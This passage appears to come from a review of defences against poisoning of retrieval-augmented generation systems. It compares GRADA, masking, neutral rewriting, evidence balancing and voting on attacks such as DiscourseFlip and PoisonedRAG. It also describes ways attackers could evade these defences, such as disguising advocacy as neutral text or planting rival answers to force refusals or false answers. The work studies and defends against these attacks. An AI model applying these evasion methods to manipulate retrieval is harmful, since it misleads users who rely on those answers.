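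One defence, GRADA, retrieves about twice as many documents as it needs and compares them with each other. It then lowers the rank of those that match the question closely but have little in common with the rest. This cut the ASV by 27% for PoisonedRAG and 28% for DiscourseFlip, but by only 9% for Topic-FlipRAG, which edits existing documents. It could also lower the rank of a legitimate document that expresses a minority view.

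Random masking makes several copies of a text with some words hidden and averages the results, so no single word can determine the ranking. It weakened attacks that depend on particular words but had little effect on DiscourseFlip.

Gong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each retrieved document in neutral language while keeping its facts. This removed nearly all the effect of UniC-RAG's commands but did little against the other attacks. That is unsurprising, because the choice of documents matters more than their wording, and five documents that argue for one side still do so after a neutral rewrite.

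The most effective defence Gong and colleagues tested was a standing instruction to stay neutral on the root topic. With this instruction, DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its reach and 45% of its ASV, so the shift fell by more than half. Most of the remaining effect came from questions about neighbouring subjects, which the instruction did not cover. The researchers call this defence insufficient, though it is a large reduction for a few lines of prompt. The operator has to guess in advance which topics attackers will target, and users get a neutral answer on those topics even when the evidence favours one side.

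### Balancing the evidence

Yang and colleagues built a defence for accurate but one-sided documents that doesn't try to identify planted text. It works between the retriever and the generator, in three steps:

1. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question.
2. The software picks the two best-ranked supporting documents, the two best-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group is short, it searches down to rank 50, and it fills any places still empty by rank alone.
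3. The prompt warns the generator that the documents may be one-sided and asks it to weigh the strongest evidence from each side.

Yang and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of choosing five documents. One picks at random from the top 20. Another, maximal marginal relevance, picks relevant documents that differ from those already picked. The scores below are for Claude Opus 4.8 with seven planted documents per topic, on the scale from −1 (opposition) to +1 (support). Each cell in the last column shows the figure for documents planted in support, followed by the figure for those planted in opposition.

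| Method | Planted in support | Planted in opposition | Planted documents among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.7 / 1.4 |
| Warning only | +0.256 | −0.291 | 1.7 / 1.4 |
| Random choice | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.0 / 0.9 |
| Balancing only | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
| Balancing and warning | +0.024 | +0.019 | 1.2 / 1.0 |

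Balancing accounted for most of the reduction, and adding the warning brought both averages closer to zero. Maximal marginal relevance retrieved fewer planted documents but left a larger shift towards opposition, so the number of planted documents matters less than whether documents from the other side are also present. The full method also brought the results for four other generators to between −0.034 and +0.063. With only two planted documents per topic, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

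The defence takes little time to run. Its classifier took 89 milliseconds per question on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer, and almost a second on an ordinary processor. When there was no attack, GPT-5.4 rated the coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it, while accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed. Two human annotators who compared 50 pairs of answers also preferred the defended system.

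These results show that the method achieves its aim, an average score near zero. But a rule that forces equal numbers of documents from each side would tend to produce that score whatever the quality of the arguments. If the classifier mostly labelled the planted documents correctly, they took more than half of the two supporting places in the first test, so the attacker was still writing much of the case for one side. An attacker who knew about the rule could instead plant weak arguments for the side they oppose. Yang and colleagues did not design their planted documents to get past the defence.

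The classifier is another weak point. It labelled 90.5% of the planted documents correctly, but for 23% to 30% of questions, at least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label. When the planted documents were in opposition and the system used balancing without the warning, answers to the questions with mislabelled documents leaned further towards the attacker's side than answers to the other questions. An attacker could try to cause such errors by writing advocacy that reads like a neutral summary.

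The balancing rule can also promote false claims on questions that aren't really contested. Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, and two planted pages that say yes are ranked 40th and 45th. An ordinary system would never show them to the generator. The balancing rule would search down to rank 50 for documents supporting the claim, find these two and give them two of the five places. The operator therefore has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides before switching the rule on.

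Balancing probably does nothing against jamming. A blocker document that calls the answer uncertain would most likely count as neutral, and because it opens with the user's question, it would rank high enough to take the neutral place.

### When sources disagree

Many proposals for preventing false answers would have the system decline to answer when the documents contradict each other. This makes it hard to plant a falsehood, but anyone who wants a refusal can easily cause one by adding a document that contradicts the others. Refusals can outnumber answers, as they did in the system for building rules described earlier.

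For example, a user asks who owns a hotel. Three of the five retrieved documents name Marsh, the true owner, and two are irrelevant. An attacker plants documents that name Bell, and these push out the irrelevant documents before those that name Marsh. The table compares three rules for combining the documents.

| Planted documents | Marsh : Bell | Refuse if any disagree | Follow the majority | Answer only with a lead of two |
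|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 : 0 | Marsh | Marsh | Marsh |
| 1 | 3 : 1 | Refusal | Marsh | Marsh |
| 2 | 3 : 2 | Refusal | Marsh | Refusal |
| 3 | 2 : 3 | Refusal | Bell | Refusal |
| 4 | 1 : 4 | Refusal | Bell | Bell |
| 5 | 0 : 5 | Bell | Bell | Bell |

The cautious rule gives the false answer only if the attacker fills the whole prompt, but a single document from the attacker is enough to make it refuse to answer. Majority voting never refuses here, but it gives the false answer once the attacker supplies three documents. Requiring a lead of two falls between these rules.

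The trade-off can be stated more generally. Let $a$ be the number of genuine documents with the right answer, $b$ the number of planted ones with a rival answer, and $m$ the lead the system requires, where $m$ is at most $a$. If the prompt has room for all of them, the smallest numbers of planted documents that work are

$$b_{\text{refusal}}=a-m+1,\qquad b_{\text{false}}=a+m$$

The number of planted documents needed to force a false answer and the number needed to force a refusal always add up to $2a+1$, where $a$ is the number of independent genuine documents. Raising $m$ by one means a false answer takes one more planted document and a refusal takes one fewer. In the table, the false answer takes slightly fewer than this predicts, because planted documents have begun to displace genuine ones. The only way to raise both numbers is to increase $a$. According to Zhang and colleagues, $a$ is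 usually one in Natural Questions, so under majority voting one planted document is enough for a tie and two outvote the genuine document.

### Does voting or weighting the sources avoid the problem?

Voting solves one version of the problem. Many blockers offer no rival answer and only claim that the facts are unknown. If the system questions each document separately and ignores every "I don't know", such a blocker has no more influence than an irrelevant page. RobustRAG's results are consistent with this. On Natural Questions, blockers made up about four of the five retrieved documents, yet the system answered 76% to 78% of the questions correctly when the blockers contained no command. When they did contain one, it refused 53% of the time.

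An attacker can respond by planting a rival answer, which does count as a vote. Separate questioning also takes one model call per document, and it works poorly for questions that need facts from two documents, since neither document contains the whole answer. On HotpotQA, RobustRAG refused to answer 22% to 24% of questions under the attacks without commands, about twice the rate on Natural Questions.

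Voting makes the problem worse on contested questions. Suppose three documents favour a car ban and two oppose it. A system that follows the majority supports the ban outright, even without an attack. An attacker can reverse the answer by replacing one supporting document with an opposing one. Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of their tests because, they said, such methods amplify polarisation.

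The other suggestion is to give more weight to trustworthy sources. In the hotel example, a land registry might count for more than ten anonymous reviews, so planted reviews could not create a tie or win the vote. Gong and colleagues mention a defence that uses signals of reliability, but they didn't test it. Weighting suits questions that have an official source, but it suits reviews and complaints much less well because the genuine ones come from the same kind of unknown author as the planted ones. It also fails if the attacker edits a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and on contested questions it lets whoever sets the weights choose which side to favour.

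Instead of giving a single answer or refusing, a system can report that three documents name Marsh and one unfamiliar website names Bell. The user then has the answer and a reason to check it, and the attacker has neither blocked the answer nor replaced it with a false one. The drawback is that one planted page can make a settled fact look disputed, as happened when chatbots presented Pravda's debunked stories as one side of "conflicting reports". Stating who published each claim and how many of the sources are independent would limit that damage, provided the system has kept that information.
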